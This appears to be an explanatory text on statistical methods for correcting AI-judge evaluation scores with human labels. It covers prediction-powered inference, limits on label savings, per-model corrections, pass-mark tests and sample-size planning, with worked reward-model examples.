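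A statistical correction uses human labels directly. It leaves the judge as it is and measures how far the judge's score differs from people's. The usual method is prediction-powered inference. The judge labels a large number $N$ of pairs, and both people and the judge label a smaller random sample of $n$ pairs. The corrected accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - j_i)$$

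where $j_i$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the same answer as the judge and 0 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ is the same for people. The first term is the ordinary AI-judged score. The second is the average difference between the human-based and judge-based scores on the sample.

Take the AI-labelled reward model from the worked example. It agrees with the judge on 90% of 10,000 pairs. People label 400 more pairs, which the judge labels as well. If the sample matches the example's proportions exactly, it looks like this:

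| Reward model's choice on the pair | Pairs | $h_i - j_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Matches both people and the judge | 288 | 0 |
| Matches the judge only | 72 | −1 |
| Matches people only | 8 | +1 |
| Matches neither | 32 | 0 |

The average difference is $(8 - 72)/400 = -0.16$, or −16 points, so the corrected score is $90 - 16 = 74\%$, the model's true accuracy by people's standard. This removes all the inflation, whoever labelled the training data. If the judge were more biased towards the reward model, the difference would grow to cancel the extra bias.

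The judge adds almost no precision, though. The differences have a variance of $80/400 - 0.16^2 = 0.1744$, and the judge-based scores have a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1744}{400} + \frac{0.09}{10{,}000}} = 0.0211$$

or 2.1 points. The 400 human labels alone also give 74%, because the reward model matches people on 296 of the 400 pairs, and the standard error of that figure is

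$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{400}} = 0.0219$$

or 2.2 points. The judge's 10,000 verdicts reduce the uncertainty by less than a tenth of a point. A million verdicts would do no better, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 differences.

A refinement gives the judge's contribution a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. Here the best weight is 0.58, which lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. Combined with the judge, the 400 human labels then give about the same precision as 477 human labels alone.

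### How many human labels a judge can save

No cleverer formula would do much better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the weighted correction is the best available among unbiased methods, meaning methods that are right on average whatever the judge's errors. The proof assumes that each item counts as simply right or wrong and that people label a random sample. Under those conditions, a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

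$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h_i$ and $j_i$. For the AI-labelled model, $\rho^2$ is 0.168, so the limit is 1.2, even with unlimited AI verdicts. For the human-labelled model it is about 1.4. The judge is less useful for the model trained on its labels, because it approves of nearly everything that model does and so says little about which choices people would reject.

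Dorner and colleagues then proved a simpler limit. If the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least one half but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, and the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. The comparison is natural for a reward model, since it and the judge both have to pick the better answer. A team whose reward model is better than its AI judge therefore can't expect the judge to reduce the number of human labels it needs by more than half.

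The worked example doesn't quite meet this condition, because the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and the reward model scores 74%. The twofold limit is therefore not guaranteed, but the first formula gives a tighter limit of 1.2.

On real data the savings were also modest. When GPT-4 judged the six models in the MT-Bench study, the limit was close to two for some and never exceeded it. On MMLU it was often much lower. In the main experiments it exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. A judge can save more if judging is far easier than the task. For instance, the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. The same limits apply when cheap crowdworkers replace experts.

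### Each model needs its own correction

A tempting economy is to measure the judge's errors once, on one model's outputs, and apply the same correction to every other model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. The method that invites it is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

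Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge marks as correct, $q_1$ is the share of truly correct answers that it marks as correct, and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ were fixed properties of the judge, one human-labelled sample would be enough for all models. When the judge is weak, the denominator is small, which magnifies any error in $q_0$ or $q_1$.

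Fiedler compared two small models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, where the answer key shows that Gemma 3 is 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (true lead: 4.8 points) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered correction for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

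Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the shared correction made the wrong ranking more extreme. Separate corrections restored the right order but exaggerated the lead. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends drawing a weaker conclusion rather than looking for a better formula.

A shared correction assumes that the judge errs in the same way on both models, which is especially doubtful in circular evaluation, where the suspicion is that the judge treats one model differently. In the worked example, the judge's score is 16 points too high for the AI-labelled model and 11.2 points too low for the human-labelled one. Subtracting 16 points from both would leave the AI-labelled model's false lead of 23.2 points unchanged. With $q_0$ and $q_1$ both measured as 0.8 on the human-labelled model, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the AI-labelled model an impossible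 accuracy of $(0.90 + 0.8 - 1)/0.6$, or 117%.

Removing the bias on average can take only a few labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a rough minimum of $2q/(2q-1)^2$ human labels for the corrected score to be less biased than the raw one, where $q$ is the judge's accuracy. This is about 4 labels for a judge with 80% accuracy and 110 for one with 55%. But a score corrected with four labels would be far too noisy to use, so the number of labels a team needs usually depends on the precision required rather than on the bias.

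### Testing against a pass mark

Some teams only need to know whether a model clears a fixed standard. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this case. The team sets a maximum failure rate $\alpha$ and uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate two numbers: how often the judge flags real failures (TPR) and how often it flags good answers by mistake (FPR). A model that fails exactly at the rate $\alpha$ should then have a share of flagged answers equal to

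$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

The judge labels a large set of the model's answers, and the model passes if the share flagged is far enough below $\alpha'$. This margin must be wider when the human sample is small, because the two rates are then less certain. With reasonably large samples, the margin keeps the chance of passing a model that should fail close to a chosen level, such as 5%.

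Feng and colleagues also derived when this test is more likely to pass a good model than a test that uses only the human labels. With $R$ as the model's true failure rate, the judge helps if

$$(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{R} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-R}\right]$$

Suppose the AI-labelled reward model must match people on at least 70% of pairs, so $\alpha$ is 0.3. The model fails on 26% of pairs. The judge flags only 31% of those failures, because it made most of the same mistakes, and it also flags 3% of the good choices. The left side is then 0.08 and the right side 0.47, so the team would do much better to ignore the judge and use only the human labels.

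In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered methods usually had more power than their test, especially with poor judges. But their test shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps in choosing another judge. They caution that subjective tasks remain difficult because the human labels are themselves noisy.

### Choosing the number of human labels

A team comparing two reward models can get by with fewer human labels, even without an AI judge. When both models prefer the same answer in a pair, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair adds nothing to the difference between their accuracies. People need to label only the pairs on which the models disagree, and the team can find those pairs without any labels.

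Let $D$ be the share of pairs on which the two models disagree, and $\delta$ the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter to the team. The number of disagreements that people should label is roughly

$$m \approx 8\left(\frac{D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$ at the 5% significance level. People label a random sample of the disagreements without seeing which model chose which answer. If they side with the first model in a share $w$ of the sample, its lead is $D(2w - 1)$.

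| Models disagree on | To detect a 1-point difference | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 800 labels | 200 | 30 |
| 20% of pairs | 3,200 labels | 800 | 130 |
| 40% of pairs | 12,800 labels | 3,200 | 510 |

In the worked example, the true difference is 4 points, and the reward models disagree on about 37% of pairs if their errors are independent. People would need to label about 670 pairs if they labelled only the disagreements, compared with 1,800 if they labelled pairs at random. This exceeds the twofold limit on what a judge could save, and it uses no AI verdicts. Adding the judge with a prediction-powered correction could reduce the 670 labels to 580 at best. In general, a judge can reduce the number of labels from $m$ to no less than $(1 - \rho^2)m$, with $\rho$ measured on the disagreements.

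Noise in the human labels increases the number of labels needed. If each label matches the majority preference 89% of the time, as the agreement rate in the MT-Bench study suggests, the measured difference shrinks by about a fifth and the team needs about 1,100 labels instead of 670.

Two policies almost never write the same answer, so in comparing them $D$ is 1 and $\delta$ is the gap between their shares of the votes. If people prefer one policy 55% to 45%, detecting that preference takes about 800 votes. A preference of 52% to 48% takes 5,000, and a team that can't collect that many should report the two policies as tied, even if an AI judge picks a clear winner.
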